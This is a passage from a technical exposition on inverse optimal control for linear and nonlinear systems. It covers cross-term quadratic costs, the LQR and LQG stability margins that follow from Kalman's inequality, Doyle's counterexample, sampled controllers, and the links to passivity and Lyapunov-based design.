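where the extra piece B'PB is the cost of the control's effect on the next state. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, a short letter, gives a separate optimality criterion for sampled plants with one input and discusses how they differ from continuous ones.

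One state variable is enough to see a difference. In continuous time, every positive gain is optimal for dx/dt = u. If the controller instead holds u constant for one unit of time, the plant becomes x₊ = x + u, and solving for the cost with R = 1 gives

Q = K²/(1 − K).

Gains between 0 and 1 therefore fit, and K = 0.5 corresponds to Q = 0.5. Gains between 1 and 2 still stabilize the plant, but the state jumps past zero at every step, and the recovered Q is negative (−4.5 for K = 1.5).

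### What a cross term lets in

Now allow the cost to contain 2x'Su, with S free. Take any gain K, any positive definite R and any symmetric P, and define the running cost as

(u + Kx)'R(u + Kx) − d(x'Px)/dt.

As in the forward problem, the last term integrates to a constant for any control that brings the state to zero, which leaves only the penalty for departing from u = −Kx. So if K stabilizes the plant, it is optimal, whatever K we started with. To see the cost in the usual form, replace the derivative by 2x'P(Ax + Bu) and expand:

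Q = K'RK − A'P − PA and S = K'R − PB.

Every quadratic cost with R positive definite that K optimizes has this form. Setting S to zero gives B'P = RK, the equation Jameson and Kreindler started from. All the restrictions earlier in this section come from that equation and from the sign of Q.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear control law that depends only on the current state is optimal for a quadratic cost with a cross term. If the cost may also include derivatives of the control, the same is true of every sufficiently smooth linear controller with internal memory.

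The simplest such cost has P = 0:

(u + Kx)'Γ(u + Kx),

where Γ is any positive definite matrix. It charges for every departure from the controller's own output and for nothing else. No control can do better than zero, and u = −Kx achieves zero. This is true even if K destabilizes the plant, because the cost is indifferent to where the state goes.

One might hope to exclude such empty objectives by requiring the running cost to be strictly positive whenever the state or the control is nonzero. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, prove that this excludes no stabilizing controller. They give the proof in discrete time and note that the result also holds in continuous time, where the construction is shorter. Let v = u + Kx be the departure from the controller. Choose any positive definite matrix Q̄ and solve

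(A − BK)'P + P(A − BK) + Q̄ = 0

for P. A positive definite solution exists because the closed loop is stable. In terms of x and v, the running cost becomes

x'Q̄x − 2x'PBv + v'Rv.

If R is large enough, the first and last terms outweigh the middle one, so the cost is positive definite. It remains positive definite after changing back from v to u.

For the cart with K = (1, 1), which fails Kalman's test, take Q̄ = I and R = 2. Write p for position, w for velocity and u for force. The construction returns the running cost

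2p² + pw + w² + (3p + 2w)u + 2u².

This cost is positive definite, and its weight on squared velocity is +1, compared with −1 in the standard form. Over a whole trajectory, it equals a constant plus twice the integral of (u + p + w)², so it only penalizes deviation from the controller K = (1, 1), even though it looks like an ordinary compromise between accuracy and effort.

The spiral has a positive definite cost too, and its meaning is easier to see:

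2(x₁² + x₂²) + u₁² + u₂² − 2(x₁u₂ − x₂u₁).

The quantity x₁u₂ − x₂u₁ is twice the rate at which the line from the origin to the point sweeps out area counterclockwise, so the cross term is a reward for circling. For a point that starts one unit from the origin, the spiral costs 1 under this objective and the straight path under K = I costs 1.5. If we remove the reward and use the cost x₁² + x₂² + u₁² + u₂² instead, the spiral costs 1.5 and the straight path costs 1.

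The same freedom produces families of equivalent costs, which have the same optimal law. Zanon and Bemporad describe how to get other costs in a family by multiplying the cost by a positive number, adding another penalty on departures from the controller, or adding the change from one step to the next in some quadratic function of the state. In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (1980), Casti gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two integral criteria to yield the same feedback law, and recovered the earlier results on quadratic costs as a special case.

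Software that finds a cost to match a given gain must separately check that the gain stabilizes the plant. Zanon and Bemporad take the plant x₊ = 0.9x + 0.1u with K = −2, which makes the state grow by 10% at each step. The cost (u + Kx)² still satisfies the Riccati equation with P = 0 and K = −2. But the equation has a second solution, P = 21 with K ≈ −0.09, whose gain is the best among those that bring the state to zero. A solver can therefore return a well-behaved cost for a destabilizing controller, even though the cost's stabilizing optimum is a different controller.

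### What makes a family of costs informative

A positive definite cost always leads to a stabilizing gain, and every stabilizing gain optimizes some positive definite cost with a cross term. Finding such a cost therefore shows only that the closed loop is stable, which is easier to check from the eigenvalues of A − BK. To learn more about a controller, we have to restrict the allowed costs so that some stabilizing gains optimize none of them.

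For the cart, the stable laws are those with k₁ and k₂ both positive. If the cost can include a free cross term, all of them fit. Without a cross term, only those with a damping ratio of at least 1/√2 (about 0.707) pass Kalman's test. If the cost can penalize only position and force, the ratio must be exactly 1/√2. A gain is unlikely to meet this last condition by accident, so a fit is evidence about the objective. But when the family of allowed costs is narrow, small errors in the gain or a slightly wrong guess about what the designer cared about will leave no cost that fits.

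Li and colleagues prefer the standard form without cross terms because of its practical meaning. Grimble (1979), in *Optimal control of linear systems with crossproduct weighting*, presented the cross term as an advantage because it allows a wider range of transient responses. However, the return difference can then violate Kalman's bound.

A flat ban on cross terms would be too strict, since some arise naturally. Suppose that the cart has friction, so that its acceleration is u − cw, and that the designer wants a smooth ride. Squaring the acceleration produces the cross term −2cwu. Sampling has a similar effect. Take the plant dx/dt = u again, hold u constant for one unit of time, and charge for x² and ru² throughout the interval, with r ≥ 0. The state moves from x to x + u, and the cost of the interval is

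x² + xu + (r + 1/3)u².

The gains that are optimal for some r range from just above 0 to 3 − √3, or about 1.27. This range includes some gains that overshoot, which were not optimal for any cost when the cross term was zero, but it still excludes K = 1.5.

The cross term in this example is harmless because the physics determines it independently of the controller. Once S and R are known, the substitution v = u + R⁻¹S'x removes the cross term and gives the standard problem with a modified plant and gain. The test becomes uninformative when S is free to depend on K, as in the cost (u + Kx)'Γ(u + Kx), which is built from the controller itself. Whoever runs the test should therefore choose the family of costs first, on grounds that do not involve the controller.

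### Matching a controller on purpose

Zanon and Bemporad make practical use of the fact that any stabilizing controller can be matched. They consider an engineer who has a well-tuned linear controller and now needs it to respect limits, such as a maximum temperature or valve opening. Model predictive control handles limits by solving an optimization problem at every step, planning several steps ahead and applying only the first action. Engineers often choose the cost for this problem by trial and error. If they instead compute a cost that the existing controller optimizes, the predictive controller will behave exactly like the old one wherever the limits do not affect its plan. An earlier version of the method, by Di Cairano and Bemporad, used a cost with no cross term, so it could match some controllers only approximately.

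In one of their examples, a plant has limits on both its input and its output. A PID controller, which responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change, breaks both limits. Clipping its input to the allowed range fails to stabilize the output. The matched predictive controller obeys both limits, and it behaves identically to the PID controller once the output reaches a region where neither limit would come into play. A cost without a cross term matches this PID gain, but another stabilizing gain on the same plant can be matched only by including a cross term, which allows a positive definite cost.

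Infinitely many costs match the controller exactly, so Zanon and Bemporad use semidefinite programming to choose one that minimizes the condition number of the cost matrix. They do this so that the optimization at each step is numerically well behaved, and the choice doesn't reflect what anyone wanted the plant to achieve. They also prove that, with the right terminal cost, the predictive controller minimizes the sum of (u + Kx)'Γ(u + Kx) over its planning horizon, subject to the limits. This sum penalizes departures from the original control law u = −Kx, which is a sensible objective here because the engineer wants to stay as close as possible to a controller that already works.

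The choice among equivalent costs matters when a limit is active. In another of their examples, three controls act on one state variable, which must not exceed 0.7. From one starting point, the original controller would take it to 0.92. With Γ = I, the predictive controller changes each control by about 0.73 to stay within the limit. If Γ instead puts a weight of 100 on the second control and 1 on the others, the controller changes the second by only 0.01 and the other two by about 1.09 each. Both costs have the same optimal law without limits, so the engineer cannot use the original gain to choose between these responses.

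## Stability margins that follow from optimality, and when they do not

A controller that passes Kalman's test also keeps the system stable under a range of errors in the model. This range follows from the inequality |1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 for any plant and weights, so it holds for any controller with a recovered cost of the standard form, as long as it measures the full state and acts in continuous time.

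### From the inequality to the margins

The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's amplification can be multiplied without making the system unstable. The phase margin is the corresponding limit on shifts in timing, measured in degrees of a cycle. American military specifications for flight control require both margins to allow for modelling errors, wear and bad calibration (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980, *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*).

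We can read both margins from the Nyquist plot of L. If we gradually deform the curve of a stable loop, the loop stays stable until the curve touches −1, where the return difference is zero.

If the gain changes by a factor g, the new curve gL touches −1 only if L passes through −1/g. Kalman's inequality keeps L out of the disc of radius 1 around −1, which covers the real axis between −2 and 0. The point −1/g lies in that interval whenever g is greater than 1/2, so the gain can rise without limit or fall by almost half without destabilizing the loop.

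A phase shift of φ multiplies L by e^(−iφ), so the shifted curve touches −1 only if L passes through −e^(iφ). That point is 2 sin(φ/2) from −1, which is less than 1 when φ is under 60 degrees. Since optimality keeps L at least 1 away from −1, the loop remains stable for any phase shift of less than 60 degrees in either direction.

The same argument, applied to a complex factor, shows that the loop stays stable when gain changes by a factor g and phase shifts by φ together, as long as g cos φ is greater than 1/2. After a 20% loss of gain, 51 degrees of phase margin remain. Not every loop tolerates this much combined change. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) analyzes a loop that tolerates a gain factor of 3.6 or a phase shift of 29.1 degrees when only one of them changes. When both change, stability is guaranteed only for gain factors between 0.63 and 1.59 and phase shifts of up to 25.8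 degrees.

A one-state plant shows that the margins guaranteed by Kalman's inequality cannot be improved. Take dx/dt = x + u, the unstable plant from Obermayer and Muckler's one-state example. Any gain above 1 stabilizes it, but the recovered state weight, K² − 2K, is admissible only for gains of at least 2. At K = 2 the weight is zero, and the law brings the state to zero with the least control effort. Here 1 + L = (iω + 1)/(iω − 1), which has magnitude 1 at every frequency, so the Nyquist plot runs along the edge of the disc. The phase margin at this gain is exactly 60 degrees, and halving the gain to K = 1 means the state no longer returns to zero.

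### Several channels at once

Interest in these margins grew out of failures. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that by 1975 optimal control had produced disappointing designs for an F-8C Crusader aircraft and a Trident submarine, which surfaced unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that, in a study of the Trident's depth controller, the loop became unstable when one of two actuators saturated.

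Engineers at the time tested one loop while holding the others at their nominal values. But when an aircraft changes speed or altitude, all its control surfaces gain or lose effectiveness together. P. K. Wong, a student of Michael Athans at MIT, proved in a 1975 master's thesis that LQR tolerates a 50% loss or an unlimited increase in gain in every channel at once. In 1976, Safonov and Athans extended the result to phase shifts of up to 60 degrees, and published it in a journal in 1977.

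The gain result has a short proof. Let each control reach the plant multiplied by its own factor gᵢ, put these factors on the diagonal of a matrix G, and write v = Kx. The Riccati equation then gives

d(x'Px)/dt = −x'Qx − v'(RG + GR − R)v.

If the matrix in brackets is positive definite, x'Px decreases and the state goes to zero. When R is diagonal, the bracket is diagonal with entries rᵢ(2gᵢ − 1), so it is enough for every factor gᵢ to exceed 1/2. Kashyap and Lessard (2023), in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators*, state the corresponding condition at each frequency, which also gives a 60-degree phase margin in each channel independently.

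If R is not diagonal, the guarantee for separate channels fails. Lehtomaki and colleagues show by example that the gain margin can then be arbitrarily small. Another example is the plant dx/dt = u in the plane, where K has the rows (33, −32) and (31, −30). KB has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, so by the conditions of the previous section K is optimal for some cost. One suitable R has the rows (962, −993) and (−993, 1025). The closed loop is stable, with roots −1 and −2, but it becomes unstable if the gain of the second control alone rises by more than 10%. Adding the same large number to the magnitude of each entry of K shrinks the margin further without moving the roots.

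Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that when R is nondiagonal, the margins are guaranteed at a point inside the controller, where the signals are mixtures of the physical controls. They advise choosing R as a multiple of the identity in the coordinates where the margins are needed, because hardware faults occur at the plant's input. In the inverse problem K is fixed, so the task is to determine whether K is optimal for some diagonal R.

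Even separate margins in every channel can miss a weakness. Another of their examples has two states, with

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u₂,

and the law u = −x. Any positive gains in the two channels leave the loop stable. But if a little over 8% of the first control signal leaks into the second with its sign reversed, the loop becomes unstable. This law fits no cost without a cross term, because KB has only one independent eigenvector. An LQR design with the same closed-loop roots uses the second state to cancel the coupling, and leaks of that kind no longer destabilize it.

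*A Multiloop Generalization of the Circle Criterion for Stability Margin Analysis* (Safonov and Athans, 1979) presents a test in which the engineer specifies a tolerance for each loop at each frequency. The test gives a single number for how far the system exceeds or falls short of that specification. The test is a sufficient condition and is generally conservative.

### Designing for a chosen margin

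A designer who needs to survive more than a 50% loss of gain can change one number in the Riccati equation. Lehtomaki and colleagues solve

A'P + PA − βPBR⁻¹B'P + Q = 0

for some β between 0 and 2, and still use K = R⁻¹B'P. With R diagonal and Q positive definite, every channel then tolerates any gain factor above β/2 and any phase shift below arccos(β/2). Ordinary LQR is the case β = 1. With β = 0.2, the gain can fall by almost 90% and the phase can shift by 84 degrees.

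The optimal gain for this equation would be βR⁻¹B'P, so the designer's gain is 1/β times an optimal one and can fall by that much more before the stability guarantee is lost. The scaled-up law is still optimal for a standard cost with a heavier state weight, but the larger gain requires more actuator effort.

As β approaches zero, the quadratic term disappears and the method works only for plants that are stable on their own. The resulting design tolerates the complete loss of any channel, which ordinary LQR does not guarantee even for a stable plant.

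### Costs with a cross term

The previous section showed that every stabilizing controller optimizes some positive definite cost with a cross term. Stabilizing controllers can have arbitrarily small stability margins, so optimality in this wider family of costs cannot guarantee any fixed margin.

For the plant dx/dt = x + u, consider the running cost

(x + u)² + 0.01x².

The cost (x + u)² + 0.01x² is positive unless both x and u are zero. Since x + u is the rate of change of the state, the cost penalizes fast movement and, more lightly, distance from zero. It does not depend on a particular controller. With v = x + u, the system becomes dx/dt = v and the cost becomes v² + 0.01x², so the optimal choice is v = −0.1x. The optimal law is therefore u = −Kx with K = 1.1, and the loop becomes unstable if the gain falls by slightly more than 9%. Reducing the weight 0.01 brings K closer to 1 and can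 make this margin arbitrarily small.

Miller (1992), in *Design of Robust Suboptimal Controllers for a Generalized Quadratic Criterion*, derives the return difference identity for such costs. For one control with R = 1 it becomes

|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + z\*Qz + S'z + z\*S,

where the last two terms can be negative. In the example, the right side is only 0.01 at zero frequency.

A cost with a cross term can still guarantee some stability margins. The right side of the identity is the running cost evaluated at the control 1 and the state z. If the running cost is at least γ²u² for every state, with γ between 0 and 1, then |1 + L| is at least γ. The loop then tolerates gain factors from 1/(1 + γ) to 1/(1 − γ) and phase shifts up to 2 arcsin(γ/2). Without a cross term, the cost is always at least u², so γ is 1 and the usual margins hold. In the example, γ is about 0.0995, which guarantees stability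 for gain losses up to about 9%, almost exactly the true limit. This fragility can be seen in the cost, which barely penalizes control when u is close to −x. Someone who recovers a cost with a cross term can compute γ to find the margins it guarantees.

Cross terms can also reduce stability margins in realistic designs. Miller designed a pitch controller for the F-20 Tigershark, a fighter that is unstable without control, and wanted to penalize fast movements of the control surfaces more than slow ones. Putting that objective into standard form created a cross term. The optimal controller handled simulated gusts well, but Miller's robustness measure was only 0.35, a calculated tolerance of 35% for loss of gain. Standard LQR guarantees 0.5, or 50%. Altering the weights raised the measure to 0.80 but increased the cost from about 4.0 to 11.1.

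Safety constraints can also invalidate the standard margin guarantees. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) finds the best linear law among those that keep the state within a safe region. The constraint fixes part of the control, and optimizing the rest leads to a Riccati equation for a modified plant, with a cross term. The standard margins do not carry over to the original plant, so the paper designs another safe controller with certified margins.

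### Margins without optimality

A controller can have good stability margins without being optimal for a standard cost. The cart controller K = (1, 1) fails Kalman's test, but the closed loop stays stable when the gain is multiplied by any positive g, because its polynomial becomes s² + gs + g. The general LQR guarantee covers gain reductions of only up to half. The phase margin is 51.8 degrees, which is below the 60 guaranteed by LQR but still good by ordinary engineering standards.

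With K = (1, 1.3), the cart tolerates any positive gain and has a phase margin of 62.3 degrees, so it meets both standard guarantees. It still fails the test because k₂² = 1.69 is less than 2k₁ = 2. The return difference dips to about 0.988, which puts the Nyquist plot just inside the forbidden disc. Gain changes alone test the disc only along the real axis, and phase changes alone test it only along an arc of the unit circle around the origin. The plot enters the disc between the axis and the arc, so neither margin detects it. A designer who cares only about these two margins has no reason to reject the controller just because it optimizes no cost function.

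### When the state has to be estimated

If the controller has only noisy measurements of some state variables and the noise is Gaussian, the controller that minimizes the expected value of the same quadratic cost applies the LQR gain to state estimates from a Kalman filter. This is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. In 1978, John Doyle showed by a counterexample that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margins.

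Doyle's plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,

where w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The controller measures x₁ with noise of intensity 1, and the state cost is q(x₁ + x₂)², with R = 1. The LQR gain is f(1, 1) and the filter gain is d(1, 1)', where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the control reach the plant multiplied by m, while the filter continues to assume that m = 1. The closed loop has a fourth-degree polynomial, and stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. The two that depend on m are

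1 + (1 − m)df and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df.

The constant term is positive only if m is less than 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so a gain increase of just over 1% destabilizes the system. If the controller could measure both states, the system with the same gain f = 10 would remain stable under any gain increase and under reductions of up to 80%. The LQG margin shrinks towards zero as q and σ increase.

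Even with small weights, the margins in this example are too small for any practical design to rely on. Both f and d are always greater than 4, so the loop can never tolerate a gain increase of more than 6.25% or a gain reduction of more than 12.5%.

Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that the LQR margins still hold at a point inside the controller, between the estimated state and the filter. The margins would also hold at the plant's input if the filter's model included the change in the plant, but an unexpected change makes the filter's predictions wrong, so the margins are no longer guaranteed there.

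The margins also depend on the noise assumed in designing the filter. In Doyle's example the same disturbance enters both state equations. Loop transfer recovery instead designs the filter as if the disturbance entered only alongside the control, and exaggerates its strength σ. With q = 1, the loop tolerates gain factors from 0.91 to 1.08 at σ = 1, from 0.52 to 6.05 at σ = 10⁶, and from 0.47 to about 167 at σ = 10¹², where the phase margin is 61 degrees. The resulting filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, because it relies far too heavily on its measurements. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) applies the technique to torque control of a geared motor.

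The problem still arises in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG with a hand-tuned controller on an example alignment system for LIGO. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding a robustness bound to the LQG problem produced controllers with acceptable margins. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) show that fragility also makes such controllers hard to learn, by proving a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that learns a controller from recorded data. Plants like Doyle's can require very large amounts of data because small errors in the estimated model greatly degrade the controller's performance.

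A controller with internal memory can still keep the LQR margins. Kashyap and Lessard study several decision-makers who each observe part of the state and predict the rest. The optimal controller has memory, as an LQG controller does, but each channel keeps the full LQR margins if B and R are block-diagonal. The gain margin can shrink severely when one decision-maker's control also acts directly on another's part of the plant.

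An LQG controller can be exactly optimal for its cost and noise model and still fail after a 1% change. Recovering that cost and noise model would therefore not show that the controller is robust.

### Sampled controllers

Acting at intervals weakens the guarantee even when the controller measures the full state. For one control with R = 1 and no cross term, the bound in discrete time is

|1 + L|² ≥ 1/(1 + B'PB).

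B'PB has no upper limit that holds for all plants, so no fixed margin holds for all plants. *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator* (Shaked, 1986) therefore gives margins that depend on the matrices of the particular regulator.

Take dx/dt = x + u again, hold the control constant for an interval h, and ask for the least-effort law that brings the state to zero. Between samples the uncontrolled state grows by a factor a = e^h, and the optimal loop tolerates gain factors from

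a/(a + 1) to a/(a − 1).

For h = 0.01, the range is about 0.50 to 100, close to the continuous-time result. For h = 1, it is 0.73 to 1.58, and the phase margin is only 21 degrees. For h = 3, changing the gain by about 5% in either direction destabilizes the loop. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, notes the general rule that the sampled margins approach the continuous ones as sampling becomes faster.

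### Changes outside the plant's input

All these guarantees apply to changes at the point where the control enters the plant, such as a weak actuator or a control surface that loses effectiveness in thin air. Zhang and Fu (1996), in *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators*, warn that an LQR may have very small margins against changes in the gain or phase of the open-loop plant.

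Doyle's plant illustrates this even with both states measured. With f = 10, the controller tolerates any rise in input gain and a loss of up to 80%. But the system becomes unstable if the influence of x₂ on x₁ weakens by slightly more than 10%, or if the sensor for x₂ reads slightly more than 10% too high while the other reads correctly. In general, the tolerance for either error is 1/f, so heavier state weights reduce it while improving the guaranteed margin.

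In aircraft control, *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) adds a disturbance estimator to an LQR and keeps the full margins at the control inputs, but at the yaw-rate measurement the gain can rise by at most 32 decibels, a factor of about 40. A controller designed by another method has equally large margins on the same plant. LQR's advantage is that Kalman's inequality guarantees its input margins at every flight condition, without a separate check for each.

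The unlimited gain margin also depends on the model being accurate at high frequencies. Kalman's inequality requires L to fall no faster than 1/ω there, but Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the response of physical systems always falls at least as fast as 1/ω². L then approaches zero from inside the forbidden disc, so a real loop violates the inequality even if the model satisfies it.

A loop with a large phase margin can still be destabilized by a short delay. The phase lag from a delay grows with frequency, and raising the gain makes the loop respond to higher frequencies. For dx/dt = x + u, the gain K = 2 has a phase margin of 60 degrees and tolerates a delay of 0.60 time units. K = 10 has a phase margin of 84 degrees and can lose almost 90% of its gain, but a delay of 0.15 time units destabilizes it.

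## Extending the test to nonlinear systems

Kalman's frequency test relies on a linear plant's response to sinusoids. A nonlinear plant turns a sinusoid into a mixture of frequencies and responds differently to large and small inputs, so it has no single curve L(iω) to inspect. Peter Moylan and Brian Anderson replaced the frequency test with a condition on the state, first at a conference in 1971 and then in the journal article *Nonlinear regulator theory and an inverse optimal control problem* (1973).

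### From the Hamilton–Jacobi equation to a test

Consider plants of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the state drifts when nothing acts on it and the matrix g(x) describes how the controls push it. Both may be nonlinear in the state, but the control still enters linearly. Let the cost be the integral of l(x) + u'u, where the state cost l is never negative.

The value function V(x) is the lowest cost achievable from the state x. Under the best control, V falls exactly as fast as cost accumulates, and under any other control it falls no faster than that. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation expresses this as

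min over u of [l + u'u + ∇V'(f + gu)] = 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. The bracket is quadratic in u and has its minimum at u = −½g'∇V. If the law u = −k(x) is optimal, then

k = ½g'∇V,

and substituting this into the equation gives

l = k'k − ∇V'f.

In the inverse problem we know k and look for V. We need a nonnegative V, zero at the origin, that satisfies the equation for k and makes l nonnegative everywhere. For any such V,

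l + u'u = −dV/dt + |u + k|²,

which is the completed square from the linear-quadratic problem again. As before, u = −k is the cheapest control that brings the state to zero, as long as it stabilizes the plant. With f = Ax, g = B and V = x'Px, the two conditions reduce to K = B'P and Q = K'K − A'P − PA.

The requirement that the state cost l be nonnegative is the nonlinear counterpart of Kalman's inequality. If the controller runs at half strength, u = −k/2, then V changes at the rate ∇V'f − k'k = −l, so l is nonnegative exactly when V never rises under this control. The completed square holds whatever the sign of l, so without this requirement every stabilizing law that has a suitable V would count as optimal.

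### A cubic example

Without control, the state of the system dx/dt = x³ + u reaches infinity in finite time from any nonzero starting point. Because the system has one state variable, the equation k = ½V' determines V up to a constant.

For the law u = −3x³, we have V' = 6x³, so V = 1.5x⁴ and

l = 9x⁶ − 6x⁶ = 3x⁶.

The law is optimal. More generally, u = −cx³ stabilizes the plant when c is greater than 1, but the recovered state cost is c(c − 2)x⁶, which is admissible only when c is at least 2. Similarly, gains between 1 and 2 stabilize the linear plant dx/dt = x + u but give an inadmissible state cost.

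A more common design cancels the nonlinearity and adds a stabilizing term: u = −x³ − x. The closed loop is then dx/dt = −x, which looks ideal. But the recovered state cost is

l = (x³ + x)² − 2(x³ + x)x³ = x² − x⁶,

which is negative when |x| exceeds 1. Letting the weight on u² vary with the state doesn't help, because in a one-state problem this only multiplies l by a positive factor.

At half gain the closed loop becomes dx/dt = ½x(x² − 1), so any state with |x| > 1 diverges. From x = 2 it reaches infinity after about 0.29 time units. If the gain falls by only 1%, the uncancelled part of x³ still exceeds the linear term once |x| is above about 9.95. The full-gain law brings every state to zero, but any fixed loss of gain, however small, makes the state diverge from some starting points.

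### The link to passivity

A system is passive if it cannot release more energy than it has stored and received. Formally, it has a nonnegative stored energy function S(x) that satisfies dS/dt ≤ u'y, where u is the input and y is the output. An electrical circuit of resistors, capacitors and inductors is passive, with voltage as the input and current as the output.

Let the plant's output be y = k(x), the signal that the controller feeds back with its sign reversed, and let S = V/2. The two conditions for optimality then give

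dS/dt = u'y + ½y'y − ½l.

If l is nonnegative, the plant may therefore generate energy of its own, but at a rate of at most ½y'y. Feeding back half of k is enough to absorb this energy.

Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, states that a law u = −k(x) is stabilizing and optimal for some nonnegative state cost if and only if the plant with output k is zero-state detectable and satisfies this energy inequality for a continuously differentiable S. Zero-state detectable means that the state converges to zero whenever the input and output both stay at zero. Moylan (1974), in *Implications of passivity in a class of nonlinear systems*, connects passivity more generally to constraints on a system's state equations and applies the result to two optimal control problems.

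For a linear plant with one input, the energy condition implies Kalman's test. Feeding back half of k changes the loop's response from L to L/(1 + ½L). A linear system is passive only if its frequency response has a nonnegative real part, and the real part of L/(1 + ½L) is nonnegative exactly when |1 + L| ≥ 1.

One consequence allows us to reject some laws without finding V. If V is twice differentiable, then at the origin

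(∂k/∂x)g = ½g'Hg,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of V. The right side is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so the left side must be too. A law that behaves near the origin like the spiral from the section on computing costs therefore fits no cost of this form, whatever it does elsewhere.

### Finding V when there are several states

With more than one state, the equation for k leaves part of V undetermined. Rodrigues, Henrion and Abedinpour Fallah (2018), in *An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control Problems*, studied two-state plants in which the control acts only on x₂. If its coefficient there is 1, integrating k = ½∂V/∂x₂ gives

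V = 2∫k dx₂ + h(x₁),

where h is an unknown function of x₁ alone. The sign condition on l then restricts h.

One of their examples is the Van der Pol oscillator, which sustains its own oscillation because its damping is negative near the origin:

dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + ½(1 − x₁²)x₂ + u.

Take the law u = −x₂, which simply adds damping. Here k = x₂, so V = x₂² + h(x₁), and the recovered state cost is

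l = (2x₁ − h'(x₁))x₂ + x₁²x₂².

For small x₂ the first term dominates and changes sign with x₂, so it must vanish, which requires h = x₁². This gives V = x₁² + x₂² and l = x₁²x₂², as Rodrigues and colleagues found. The law still damps the oscillator at half gain, but at any lower gain the origin becomes unstable and the oscillation returns.

For a given k, both conditions are linear in V, so the search is convex, as it was for linear plants. But the unknown is now a function instead of a few matrices, and the inequality must hold at every state. The search can also fail because no suitable V exists. *Inverse Optimal Control and Passivity-Based Design for Converter-Based Microgrids* (2023) warns that an arbitrary stabilizing law may have no inverse-optimal interpretation, and that giving each node of a network its own controller does not guarantee one.

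Sometimes the state cost is known and only the weight on control is unknown. In trajectory tracking, for example, the state cost is the distance from the desired path, but it is hard to say how much control effort should count. Nakano (2021), in *Inverse stochastic optimal controls*, considers this problem for noisy systems over a finite period. Under smoothness assumptions, the optimal control determines the weight uniquely if, at some time, the control has a positive probability of being nonzero and strictly inside its limits. With an additional condition of the same kind, the recovered weight also varies continuously with the control, so small errors in the control cannot make the weight jump.

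Both requirements matter. When the optimal control u is inside its limits, the derivative of the control penalty, 2θu for a weight θ, must balance terms determined by the rest of the problem. If u is zero, θ drops out of the equation. Nakano gives a plant, dX/dt = u²X with X starting at or above zero, in which any control can only increase the final cost, so zero control is optimal for every positive weight.

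### Margins for nonlinear and noisy systems

The guaranteed tolerance of a 50% gain reduction and the 60-degree phase margin also hold for nonlinear plants, although such plants have no frequency response. Torkel Glad had derived gain margins for nonlinear systems with one input and no noise. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable Nonlinear Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extended the result to several inputs, random disturbances and errors with memory, such as a lag in an actuator.

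Suppose the signal w reaches the plant in place of k, so that u = −w. Then

dV/dt = −l − k'(2w − k).

If the integral of k'w always exceeds half the integral of k'k by a small margin, V stays bounded and the state goes to zero. A constant gain factor above ½ meets this condition. If w is a linearly filtered version of k, the integral of k'w can be written as an integral over frequency, and the condition holds when the real part of the filter's response stays above ½ at every frequency. A pure phase shift of φ has real part cos φ, which is above ½ for shifts of less than 60 degrees. The frequency analysis applies only to the actuator error, so the plant can be nonlinear.

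The proof assumes that the controller measures every state variable exactly, the dynamics are linear in the control, and the control penalty is a weighted sum of squares, one for each control channel. It also assumes that an optimal law exists, with a continuously differentiable value function that satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, is positive away from the origin and does not approach zero at large distances. Nonlinear problems often violate the smoothness assumption, but Tsitsiklis and Athans suspected that similar results would hold if smoothness failed only on some subset of states.

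With noise, the meaning of stability depends on whether the noise vanishes at the target state. If it does, the controller can minimize expected total cost, and the state still converges to the target with probability 1 under the permitted errors. If the noise never stops, total cost is infinite, so the controller minimizes the long-run average cost instead. The only guarantee is then that each path keeps returning to some bounded region. Its excursions from that region may grow without limit, as they typically do even under the unperturbed optimal law.

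Penalizing large controls more steeply reduces how much gain the loop can lose and remain stable. If the penalty is u²ⁿ, the gain factor must stay above 1 − 1/(2n), which is ½ for a quadratic penalty and ¾ for u⁴. For dx/dt = x + u with only u⁴ in the cost, the best stabilizing gain is 4/3, and the loop stops converging after exactly a 25% loss.

### Designing backwards from a Lyapunov function

Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for a chosen cost is impractical for most nonlinear plants with more than a few states, because the computation grows too quickly with the number of states. Designers can avoid the equation by choosing V first and deriving the cost from it. Grüne dates the peak of this research to the 1990s and points to monographs by Freeman and Kokotović and by Sepulchre, Janković and Kokotović.

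The starting point is a control Lyapunov function: a positive function V, zero only at the target, that some control can always decrease. Write a = ∇V'f for the rate at which V changes without control, and b = g'∇V for the effect of the control on it. V is a control Lyapunov function if a is negative at every state other than the target where b is zero. Eduardo Sontag's formula then gives a stabilizing law directly:

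u = −b(a + √(a² + |b|⁴))/|b|²,

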